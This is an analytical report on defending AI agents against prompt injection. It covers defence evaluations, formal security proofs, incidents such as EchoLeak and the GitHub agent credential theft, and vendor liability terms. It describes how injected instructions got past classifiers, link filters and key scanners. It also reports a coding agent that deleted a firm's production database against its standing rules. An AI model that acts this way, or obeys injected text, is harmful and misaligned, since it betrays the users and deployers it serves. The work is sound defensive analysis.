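Progent held, and its creators had found similarly low attack success rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, when they ran adaptive attacks with GPT-4o. But the new test was mild. The researchers wrote one template by hand and didn't keep revising it until it worked, which the attackers in the 2025 study did. They suspect that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why the supposedly stronger attack did worse on average. The zeros for office tasks are not evidence that Progent works, because the small model ignored the injections even without it.

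LaunchSafe also left out the attack that matters most for a payments assistant, one that uses only the tools the task already permits. It plans to test that attack next, and it acknowledges that the work hasn't been peer reviewed. LaunchSafe builds security products on controls of this kind, so an independent repeat would be more useful than a larger study by the same company.

Progent also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by 40% compared with no defence, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Many of the extra calls come from having a model write and update the rules. A firm that wrote its own fixed rules for the accounts assistant would avoid those calls and remove the part of Progent that this attack targeted.

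### What a proof can guarantee

A defence that stops every attack in a test might still fail against another. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead uses proofs, checked with the proof-checking program Isabelle. The paper compares an agent with a hypothetical copy that follows the same plan under the same runtime rules, but whose model never obeys outside text.

Suppose the attacker sends the same input twice, and only the user's private data differs between the two runs. If he then sees different messages, he can tell the two sets of data apart, and that pair counts as a leak. Write L(agent) for all the pairs that some input lets him tell apart. The agent is relatively secure if

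L(agent) ⊆ L(twin)

In other words, the attacker learns nothing from an injection that he couldn't have learned through the agent's normal work. If the accounts assistant tells any supplier who asks when an invoice is due for payment, an injection that triggers this reply does no extra damage. An injection that makes the assistant include the firm's bank balance does extra damage, because the twin would never send it.

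An agent can meet this definition even if it leaks a whole secret when hijacked. Suppose its job is to tell people whether they have guessed a code correctly. The twin confirms or rejects one guess at a time, while the hijacked agent sends the whole code. The agent still passes because, for any two codes, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol also defines a stricter version, which this agent fails.

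His main result is that a "fence" makes an agent relatively secure, whatever its plan. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model follows injected instructions, and that every call and every outside text passes through the system's checks. The attacker sees the content and order of the messages he receives, but not refused requests or precise timing. The fence also prevents useful work. For example, an assistant that loses its email tool when it opens an invoice can't answer the supplier.

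Dongol applies the definition to 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, at least against the attack he models, nine leak, and for six the answer depends on the assumptions. Several bear on defences that developers already use:

- Marking outside text fails for every possible marking, unless the model can be relied on to respect it.
- Labels in the style of CaMeL stop private data from leaving, but in his example they also block the honest reply. If the attacker can see refused requests, data may leak through those.
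- Labels that follow data but not decisions can miss a leak. If a plan sends "1" or "0" depending on what the quarantined model reports about private notes, both messages are harmless in themselves, yet the choice reveals something. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap, which Dongol has not yet analysed.
- If a user approves the use of a tool, an injected call can use up the approval first. Approving the exact message prevents this, though the timing of the message may still give something away.

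Garby and colleagues found related faults in CaMeL's label tracking. When a program changes a variable only if a secret condition holds, CaMeL adds the secret label only if the change happens. Otherwise the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. A second fault lets a program learn one bit of a secret from whether a policy blocked it, then run again to learn the next bit. The attacker doesn't write CaMeL's programs, so exploiting either fault seems to require a program that happens to leak in one of these ways. The team built its own agent on a system whose label tracking has machine-checked proofs. Two attacks still succeeded in 1,296 banking runs under attack.

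Dongol's proofs cover only leaks of private data, so they leave out hijacking that leaks nothing, such as the stranger's change to the ledger. They also exclude agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because such an agent has no fixed plan for the twin to follow. Most general-purpose agents work this way, as does the original accounts assistant.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

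If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% over ten attempts and 99.3% over 1,000. It passes 50% at the 139th attempt. At 0.01% per attempt, the chance over 1,000 attempts is 9.5%. Cutting the rate by a factor of fifty therefore greatly reduces the risk to a firm that receives a thousand hostile invoices, but few firms would accept the remaining risk with a large bank balance at stake.

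Real attempts are rarely independent. They may succeed less often than the formula predicts, because a model that ignores one hidden paragraph will probably ignore a similar one. Claude Opus 4.5's results on Gray Swan's test, which Narisetty and colleagues also quote, show a 4.7% success rate for one attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. Presumably some scenarios were much harder than others, and further attempts at the hard ones added little. A security team that blocks a sender after the first few failures would lower the rate further.

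Attempts may also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because the attacker learns. Fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against Spotlighting, but attacks that used feedback from earlier failures succeeded more than 95% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the agent can test attacks on it privately, so the first malicious email the firm receives may succeed.

The success rate of a single attack attempt is therefore a poor basis for choosing an agent. A buyer should know how the rate rises with the number of attempts, and whether the attackers could learn from earlier attempts.

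### Narrow agents and general-purpose agents

The results favour deterministic controls for narrow agents. An accounts assistant, for example, has few tools and mostly predictable steps, and accountants can say which payments should never go through. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in either of the AgentDojo evaluations of the full system, and the one independent adaptive attack on a rule-checking layer did no better than the standard attack. The known leaks either reveal little information or depend on assumptions that a careful developer can check. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody in these studies made a sustained attempt to defraud such an agent through its payment tool. A well-trained model is still worth paying for, because no policy catches every false amount that a quarantined model might report.

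For general-purpose agents, there isn't yet good evidence for any of the three approaches. Training leaves the agent free to do harder tasks, but it fails often enough for a persistent attacker to exploit, and nobody outside the vendors has shown how the newest models hold up after thousands of adaptive attempts. Plans and policies blocked too much of the work on Li and colleagues' harder tasks, although those tests used older models and a better planner might recover some of it. Until someone shows that, a firm with a general-purpose agent has reason to keep it away from anything the firm can't risk losing.

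Researchers could settle the dispute by testing one current model in three set-ups: with only the vendor's safeguards, inside an architecture like CaMeL with its policies switched on, and behind a policy engine that a deployer has configured. The tasks should be as open-ended as AgentDyn's, and some of the attacker's goals should be achievable with tools that the user's task needs. The same skilled people and automated attackers should attack each set-up, with full knowledge of the defence and thousands of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol with some of these features, including a count of how often the agent asks for approval. The testers should also record the hours spent writing policies.

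If the model's failure rate without the architecture stayed near zero after thousands of attempts, there would be little reason to add an architecture that prevents the agent from completing some tasks. If the model's failure rate rose while the architecture's stayed flat, and the architecture still completed most of the tasks, it would be hard to justify relying on training.

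## What failed in actual incidents, and who repaired it

In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from a website chat agent to copy customer records from hundreds of companies. Two months earlier, a security firm had published a way to steal documents from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email, though no criminal is known to have used it. Such a demonstration proves that an attack works on a real product, but a real attack also shows that somebody thought it worth the effort, and it leaves victims with losses to recover.

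### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the email and files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a vulnerability, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal what Copilot retrieves. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, it retrieves the email along with the firm's own documents, follows the instructions, and puts confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software tries to load the image as soon as the answer appears, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

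Microsoft had three barriers in the way:

- A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections. The attackers worded the email as a request to its human reader, and the classifier missed it.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but not a less common one.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker.

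The classifier is a probabilistic control, so supporters of architectural defences would expect it to fail sometimes. But the filter and the browser rule are deterministic, and they failed too. Microsoft wanted to stop outsiders from receiving company data, and neither rule enforced exactly that. Reddy and Gujral recommend access rules based on where text came from, which would come closer to that goal. They also suggest putting tags around outside text, which is much weaker protection against an adaptive attacker.

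Microsoft also had some warning, because EchoLeak extended a kind of leak already known from other products (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before either company published anything. Customers didn't have to do anything, and could have done little, because Microsoft ran the classifier, the filter, the browser rule and the Teams service. Microsoft reportedly added an option to keep outside email away from Copilot only when it made the repairs.

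EchoLeak is "real-world" in the sense that it worked on a product that thousands of businesses used, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. A victim would probably not have noticed, since the email told Copilot not to mention it and the theft left only what looked like a broken image. Microsoft was in a better position to check than its customers.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

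Salesloft sells Drift, a chat agent that talks to visitors on customers' websites. Drift passes the visitors' enquiries to other services, especially Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records. For this, Salesloft stored tokens that gave Drift access to its customers' accounts on those services.

Salesloft said in a statement reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* that attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's systems at Amazon and took the tokens. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially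 affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, The Hacker News reported.

This was a breach of an agent because the thieves took the agent's credentials. They didn't have to trick a language model, and an ordinary web form with the same tokens would have been just as useful to them. The case is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection, but better evidence of what can happen when one company stores powerful credentials for many others.

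Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, reported that on 17 August the thieves copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste keys into such messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

Salesloft and Salesforce acted quickly to revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, but warnings to customers were slow. Cloudflare heard that it was a victim three days later. In its first public notice, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out. A firm that followed those instructions would have shut the thieves out but would have had no reason to check what they had taken. On 28 August Google warned that the thieves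 had also used Drift tokens to read email, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Krebs on Security lists Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services involved.

Several parties could have limited the damage. Salesloft could have better protected its GitHub account and its store of tokens. Cloudflare now recommends that firms restrict which internet addresses outside applications can connect from. That restriction would have made a copied token harder to use. Cloudflare also recommends least privilege for these applications. A chatbot that lets visitors contact a company presumably doesn't need to export years of support messages.

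Salesloft, Salesforce and Google could revoke tokens for everyone, but each customer had to search its own data and replace any keys it found. Those customers and the people whose details they held bore the loss. Cloudflare accepted responsibility towards its own customers, telling them that "we are responsible for the choice of tools we use", but that doesn't settle what Salesloft might owe Cloudflare.

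In another attack, hackers targeted users of coding agents by planting malware in Microsoft's GitHub repositories, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. Security researchers found that the malware would steal users' credentials when they opened the code in tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Microsoft shut down more than 70 repositories, but users who had opened the code would have to replace their credentials themselves. If the coding tool ran in an isolated environment that held no credentials, there would be little for such malware to steal.

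### PocketOS

An agent with too much access can do as much damage by accident. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a login problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says he didn't know it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the database's backups in the same volume, so a single request deleted both in nine seconds.

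Cursor's standing instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Afterwards the agent produced what Crane calls a written confession, listing the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* rightly advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. When asked why it did something, a model produces a plausible explanation from the text in its input, and this may not be the real cause. The confession does suggest that the rules were in the agent's input and weren't enough to stop it.

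Crane blames Cursor for relying on such rules and Railway for almost everything else. Railway's tokens could not be limited to one kind of operation, and its system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, although a customer might reasonably expect something sold as a backup to survive.

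PocketOS restored a copy from three months earlier, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. The Verge reports that the missing data was eventually recovered. Until then, much of the burden fell on rental firms that had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway.

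A narrower token, a confirmation step or a separate backup would have helped here, as it would against an attacker, but a prompt injection filter would have made no difference.

### Two penetration tests by IBM

Companies seldom let outsiders examine their commercial agents, so most research on agent flaws covers open-source software. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examines whether commercial agents, which usually go through stricter reviews, are any safer. It reports two penetration tests from 2025, in which a team at IBM Research attacked unnamed products to find their flaws. In one test, the team worked on a separate copy of the product and could read its code, though the team says a determined attacker could have managed without the code.

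That product repairs bugs in software projects. Anyone can report a bug, and when the project's owner tags the report, the agent reads it and proposes a repair. The testers hid instructions in a report so that the owner couldn't see them on the page. If the report contradicted the code, the agent often followed the report, so an attacker could steer it towards a harmful repair. When an injection failed, the agent posted detailed feedback, which an attacker could use to refine the attack on his own project before trying a valuable one.

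The testers also took over the computer the agent ran on. The agent's developers had allowed only certain commands, but two of these could launch other programs. The testers used them to open a connection to their own server and found copies of other projects that used the agent.

The second product lets customers build agents, and it ran their code on the vendor's computers with few restrictions. The testers prompted its model for code that would give them remote control of the machine. The model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. Customers could also run code without the model by using a debugging screen. On the machine, the testers found security certificates, internal addresses, and data from earlier sessions that might have belonged to other users.

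Afterwards, Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The first team replied that users who tag a report are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an owner can't meaningfully consent to instructions that the page hides. The team had also relied on the company's existing monitoring, which didn't flag the attack because the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service. The second product's designers had assumed that customers would add their own safeguards before deploying an agent.

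The researchers conclude from this that developers often delegate security to the model, through vague prompts, or to users who can't fully judge the risks. Two tests are a very small sample, and they support only half of the claim well. Both products left some of the protection to users who were badly placed to provide it. But there is no record that either team relied mainly on a prompt, and the first had written actual rules, though poor ones. PocketOS is a better example of relying on a prompt, because Cursor's ban on destructive commands was an instruction that the model could ignore.

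Eykholt and colleagues think few developers will ever have the expertise to secure an agent, so they want researchers to provide ready-made sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple command. A good sandbox would have kept the testers away from other people's projects, but it would not have prevented the agent from proposing a harmful repair, because the agent is meant to propose repairs.

### OpenClaw

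The same team examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The assistant can run commands, use a browser and read files on its owner's computer.

OpenClaw's contributors had added lists of who may talk to the assistant, sandboxes for its tools and malware scans for its add-ons. But the rules apply at several levels, from the whole system down to a single tool, and an owner can struggle to work out which rule takes precedence. An automatic audit may miss a valid rule that permits something the owner meant to forbid.

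OpenClaw's main session runs outside the sandbox by default, usually with all its owner's permissions, so it can change its own code and settings. In theory, a hidden instruction in a web page or a photo could get it to turn off its defences and give an attacker lasting control of the computer. Eykholt and colleagues distinguish this risk from an ordinary bug like CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker run code after a single click. Programmers can patch such a bug without otherwise changing the product, but to remove the larger risk they would have to restrict the access that makes OpenClaw attractive.

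OpenClaw's contributors could have made the sandbox the default, and a careful owner could run the assistant on a spare computer with its own accounts. But the owner is often also the deployer and the only person handling its security, and would have to notice a breach, repair the computer and bear the loss alone.

### Three bounties and no public warning

Some software projects use an AI agent to examine the bug reports and code changes that outsiders submit. GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs, can start the agent as soon as a submission arrives. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack, developed with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, that worked on three such agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan,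 2026) explains that instructions in a submission could make the agents reveal the project's secret keys on GitHub itself, where the attacker could collect them.

All three agents read text from strangers, had access to secret keys and could run commands, so they had every property in Meta's Rule of Two. GitHub had protected its agent best. Its software hid keys from the commands the agent ran, scanned outgoing changes for keys and blocked connections to unapproved addresses. Guan got around all three protections because the keys were still readable in neighbouring programs, a simple encoding disguised them from the scanner, and GitHub's own address was on the approved list. As with EchoLeak, the data left through an address the company trusted.

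The companies' replies differed:

- Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid $100 and blocked one of the commands Guan had used. It also added a warning to its documentation that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted submissions.
- Google accepted the report and paid $1,337.
- GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue without significant risk. After Guan supplied more evidence, it called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation", said it was exploring further restrictions and paid $500.

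None of the three companies assigned a CVE number (a public identifier for a software flaw) or published an advisory. Lyons (2026) first reported the story for The Register in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, and the companies did not answer the publication's questions. Guan told Lyons that some projects were certainly still using vulnerable versions and might never learn they were at risk.

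Anthropic in effect argues that its tool was never meant for strangers' submissions, so a project that uses it on them has made a mistake. This argument has some merit, because GitHub by default withholds secret keys from jobs that run on code from outsiders' copies of a project, and an attack through such a submission works only if the project's owner has overridden that default. But a tool that looks for security problems in proposed code is most useful when the code comes from someone the project doesn't trust. And if Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, adding a paragraph to the documentation was a poor way to warn people who had already installed the tool.

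The repair was incomplete too. Guan points out that another command gives the same result as the one Anthropic blocked. He recommends listing the tools an agent may use, instead of those it may not, and giving each key only the permissions it needs. Anthropic, Google and GitHub could make those the default settings. Until they do, each project has to choose them itself, and it will do so only if it hears about the problem.

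### Why CVE numbers fit agents badly

A CVE entry normally names a product and its vulnerable versions, so a security team can search the firm's computers for those versions and install a repaired one. This sometimes works for agents. EchoLeak and OpenClaw's one-click bug both have CVE numbers, although Microsoft had already repaired EchoLeak, so customers didn't need to act. The projects that used Claude Code Security Review did need to act, but they had no CVE number to search for.

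The GitHub attacks are harder to assign a number to, because no single component was plainly broken. In the attack on Anthropic's tool, the model followed a stranger's instructions, as every model sometimes does. The harness put the stranger's text into the prompt and let the model run commands with access to the keys. The project owner's configuration let a stranger's submission start a job that had those keys. Changing any one of these could have stopped the attack, so it isn't obvious whether an entry should name the model, the harness or the configuration.

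There also isn't always a repaired version to recommend. A CVE entry that declared Anthropic's next release safe would have been wrong if another command had the same effect. A vendor can also replace the model behind a harness without changing the harness's version number. If the new model resists the attack 99 times in 100, the harness is less vulnerable but not safe, whereas a CVE entry lists a version as either affected or unaffected. Severity also depends on configuration, since a tool can't leak keys in a project that gives it none.

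This may explain why a vendor would hesitate to assign a vulnerability number to every successful injection, since a list of wordings would soon be out of date. But part of the flaw in Anthropic's tool was in ordinary software. The harness passed the project's keys to a program that the model controlled. Particular versions did this whatever model they used, so Anthropic could have numbered and repaired the flaw like any other bug.

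An advisory is easier still, because it is a public notice that doesn't require a repaired version. Anthropic could have warned the maintainers of every project that strangers' submissions might expose the project's keys, and recommended that a person approve each outside contributor's submission before the tool runs. Anthropic now recommends that setting in its documentation, but maintainers who installed the tool earlier have little reason to reread the instructions.

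### The cases side by side

| Case | Type | Main missing barrier | Who could have supplied it | Who repaired it | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | A rule that keeps company data from outsiders by any route | Microsoft | Microsoft | No known victims |
| Drift | Real attack | Well-protected tokens with narrow uses | Salesloft, Salesforce and customers | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google revoked tokens; customers replaced exposed keys | Customers, and people whose data they held |
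| Microsoft's repositories | Real attack | Isolation of coding tools from users' credentials | Makers of the tools, and users | Microsoft removed repositories | Users whose credentials the malware took |
| PocketOS | Accident | Narrow tokens, confirmation of deletions, separate backups | Railway and PocketOS | PocketOS restored an old copy; the rest came back later | PocketOS and the rental firms |
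| IBM's tests | Demonstration | Isolation of the agent's computer | Developers of the products | Unclear | No known victims |
| OpenClaw | Flaws found by researchers | A sandbox that is on by default | Contributors and owners | Contributors added other defences | Owners, if someone attacks them |
| GitHub agents | Demonstration | Separation of strangers' text from keys and commands | Anthropic, Google, GitHub and project owners | Anthropic, in part | No known victims |

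These seven cases show that a barrier sometimes fails, but not how often. Researchers tend to test well-known products and publish the attacks that work. Victims speak up when they have to warn customers or, like Crane, when they are angry. An attack that a policy engine blocks rarely makes the news, so nobody can use a list like this to compare agents with and without a given control.

The largest known loss came from stolen tokens, not prompt injection, but that may be partly because investigators can see token theft more easily. Salesforce's logs recorded what the thieves did with Drift's tokens, whereas a successful EchoLeak attack would have looked to the employee like a broken image. There could be many more victims of prompt injection than published cases suggest.

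Hindsight also affects which safeguard people think was missing. Most of these incidents could have been prevented in several ways, and people tend to pick the measure that somebody else should have supplied. Crane emphasises that Railway's token had too much power, while Railway could point out that PocketOS had left the token in a file.

In at least five of the seven cases, the agent or its credentials could do things that the task didn't require. That might be less common among agents that have never made the news, but a firm can check its own agents without knowing how common it is. PocketOS could have discovered the problem by testing whether its domain token could delete data on a volume that held nothing of value.

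## The case that the deployer should answer for a breach

When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the companies behind the agent, Cursor and Anthropic, had no practical way of knowing that PocketOS's files held such a powerful token, but PocketOS could have found out. People who think the deployer should answer for a breach start from this difference. By "deployer" they mean the whole company, not its security team, which may have had no say in buying the agent.

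*It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, describes the deployer as the business that turned the agent on, gave it credentials and pointed it at a task. The firm with the accounts assistant did all of that. It chose the mailbox, the ledger login and the payment rules, and the model vendor had no say in them. Another customer might use the same model to sort enquiries from the public, where the stranger's hidden paragraph would do little harm.

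The deployer also gets most of the benefit. It saves a clerk's wages, while the vendor earns a fee based on how much text the model processes, not on how much money passes through the ledger. A vendor that had to repay diverted payments would need to inspect every customer's set-up or raise its prices for everyone, including customers whose agents can't make payments. The deployer can compare each task's risk with its savings, and give the task back to a clerk if the savings are too small.

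A firm would also have less reason to do the dull work of narrowing logins, writing payment rules and phoning suppliers if somebody else covered the losses. That work makes a large difference, because the same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another, as Claude Opus 4.6 was.

Finally, if a fraudster had deceived a human clerk with a well-written letter, the firm would still have had to pay the real supplier. It would be odd if the firm could escape that debt by replacing the clerk with software.

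### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada made a similar argument in a case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. The chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled. In Dickinson Wright's account, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was basically a separate entity, responsible for its own bad answer. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline to what the chatbot had said.

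Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result. It points to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore can't claim that its agent acted independently.

Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages, once had rules much closer to Air Canada's argument. Those rules described agents as responsible for what they posted, according to AINews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. After Meta bought the site, it replaced the rules with terms that give agents no legal standing and make each user "solely responsible" for their agent.

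The Air Canada case supports only part of the argument about breaches. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and the passenger claimed against the airline, not the software's supplier. By the ruling's reasoning, the firm can't tell Harlow Paper that the assistant, rather than the firm, is responsible for the lost money. But the ruling didn't address whether a deployer that has paid an outsider can recover the money from its suppliers, which depends largely on its contracts with them.

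### What the vendors' contracts say

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) come close to stating the argument from control. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give OpenAI's agentic features, and is "responsible for actions they take". The customer must also provide suitable oversight, including reviewing what the agent does, and is responsible for any purchases it makes. OpenAI does not verify third-party apps, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' software, and tells customers not to enable one unless they know and trust the software behind it.

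Google's December 2025 *Gemini Enterprise* terms make the customer "solely responsible" for configuring its agents and authorising their access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which have no clause specific to agents, make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account" and for judging when a person should review the model's output. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms is more explicit, and makes the user responsible for all the actions Claude takes.

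None of these clauses makes an exception for actions that an outsider caused. An outsider who steers the accounts assistant acts through the firm's account, so on a plain reading the firm is responsible for what he does there.

Three other kinds of clause determine how much the firm could recover. A warranty disclaimer says that the supplier doesn't promise the service will work well, usually by selling it "as is". A liability cap limits what the supplier has to pay if it is at fault anyway. An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of its contract with companies, and Anthropic's current terms are similar on all three:

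| Clause | OpenAI (older Business Terms) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is", with no promise that it is secure | "As is", with no promise that outputs are accurate |
| Liability cap | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities |
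| What the vendor's indemnity covers | Claims about intellectual property | Claims about intellectual property |
| What the customer's indemnity covers | Claims about its inputs, its applications or its misuse of the service | Claims about its inputs and data, or its misuse of the service |

OpenAI's current contract, the Services Agreement, may differ in detail, but the version OpenAI (2025) put online makes the customer responsible for all activities under its account, much as the older terms did. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which records the contract as of August 2026, shows that OpenAI still excluded indirect losses. Anthropic excludes them too, and its list of exclusions includes lost profits, lost data and the cost of a substitute service. Anthropic applies its liability cap even to claims of negligence or strict product liability, as far as the law allows.

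The vendors do accept some responsibility for security. In the older terms, OpenAI promises to run a security programme for its own systems, with staff logins that follow least privilege and a process for responding to incidents. If attackers broke into OpenAI's network because it had neglected these duties, a customer could claim for indirect as well as direct losses, though only up to the cap. This division fits the argument from control, since each party answers for the systems it runs.

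The indemnities fit it less well. Anthropic defines inputs as whatever the customer or its users submit to the service, which probably includes the stranger's invoice once the harness has passed it to the model. If Harlow Paper sued Anthropic over the missing money, the firm would apparently have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of the law. The terms cap both parties' liability in general, but neither side's indemnity is capped, so the firm's exposure to claims about hostile text is unlimited.

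The "customer" in a vendor's contract is whoever holds the account, often the agent developer. If the firm bought the accounts assistant from a software company, it may have no contract with the model vendor. The software company bears the risk first and has good reason to pass it on. Cognition makes a coding agent, and its *Master Services Agreement* makes the customer responsible for all uses of the service. Tool providers have similar clauses. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms June 2026* (2026) says that in its marketplace, the actions of third-party tools that count as authorised users now bind the customer. The loss moves down the chain until it reaches a company with nobody to pass it to, normally the deployer.

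### A diverted payment of $500,000

Suppose the firm's own engineers had built the accounts assistant on a rented model, and a hidden instruction diverted a $500,000 payment. The firm had paid the vendor $60,000 over the previous 12 months. These figures are invented, but the terms are modelled on the contracts above.

| How the firm's claim against the vendor ends | Most the firm recovers | Loss left with the firm |
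|---|---|---|
| The claim fails, because the vendor sold the service "as is" | $0 | $500,000 |
| The claim succeeds, and the cap equals 12 months' fees | $60,000 | $440,000 |
| The claim succeeds, but the agent ran on a beta service with a $1,000 cap | $1,000 | $499,000 |
| The firm proves gross negligence, and the contract lifts the cap for it | $500,000 | $0 |

With the ordinary cap, the firm bears at least $440,000. The third row follows Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which limit liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. That limit matters for agents because companies often release new agent features as previews.

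Even $60,000 would be hard to get. The firm would have to show that the vendor had broken a promise or a legal duty, and the vendor promises very little in the contract. The vendor could also argue that a payment to a thief is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. Gross negligence means far more than an ordinary mistake, and a vendor that trains its model against injections and publishes its failure rates would have a good defense.

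If the firm had bought the assistant instead, it would claim against the agent developer under their contract. The developer could try to recover the money from the model vendor, but under terms like Anthropic's, its claims combined would be capped at the fees it paid the vendor over 12 months. If one hidden paragraph worked on a hundred of the developer's customers, the developer could run out of money before it had paid them all, so it may need to cap its liability in its own contracts to stay in business.

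Insurance could cover some of the firm's loss, depending on the wording of the policy. Crime policies generally pay for stolen money, while cyber policies mainly cover the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems. The invoice fraud doesn't clearly fall under either. The ledger accepted a valid login and a clerk released the payment, so an insurer that pays only for unauthorised access might say there wasn't any. A policy that covers employees who are tricked into paying might not mention software that is tricked into drafting the payment. The firm would want written answers on both points, and on any exclusion for AI, before it gave the assistant access to the ledger.

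Supporters of deployer responsibility also argue that insurers can price a deployer's risk more easily than a model vendor's. An insurer can ask a deployer which logins its agent holds and who approves its payments, then set the premium accordingly. An insurer covering the vendor for the same losses would have to estimate the habits of every firm that uses the model.

### What the deployer cannot see or change

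Dickinson Wright reported on 9 November 2026 that one of the biggest AI developers had changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The description fits Meta, whose revised Commercial Terms took effect on 30 October. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reproduces the new wording, under which customers "assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features and their output.

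Meta also has separate terms for its Business Agents, which can answer customers' questions on WhatsApp. According to National Law Review, these terms require a business to indemnify Meta against claims arising from the business's use of the agents. If an agent misstated a shop's refund policy, the shop might have to compensate the customer and pay for Meta's lawyers too. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that Meta's earlier terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and 12 months' payments.

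National Law Review objects that the customer is least able to see how the model behaves, while Meta builds and controls it. Likewise, the firm using the accounts assistant can't examine the model's training, and the vendor may replace the model with one that is easier to fool without telling the firm.

A supporter of deployer responsibility would reply that employers can't inspect a clerk's mind either. They limit what one clerk can do alone, and a firm can use a policy engine to limit an agent in the same way. This reply is good for a narrow agent but weaker for one whose developer has left no room for such controls.

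Small firms also can't negotiate the terms. Meta treats continued business use as acceptance and tells businesses that disagree to stop using its products, which National Law Review considers unrealistic for most organisations. Even large buyers may be unable to change some clauses. OpenAI's (2026) contract for US government buyers still makes the customer responsible for all activities under its account.

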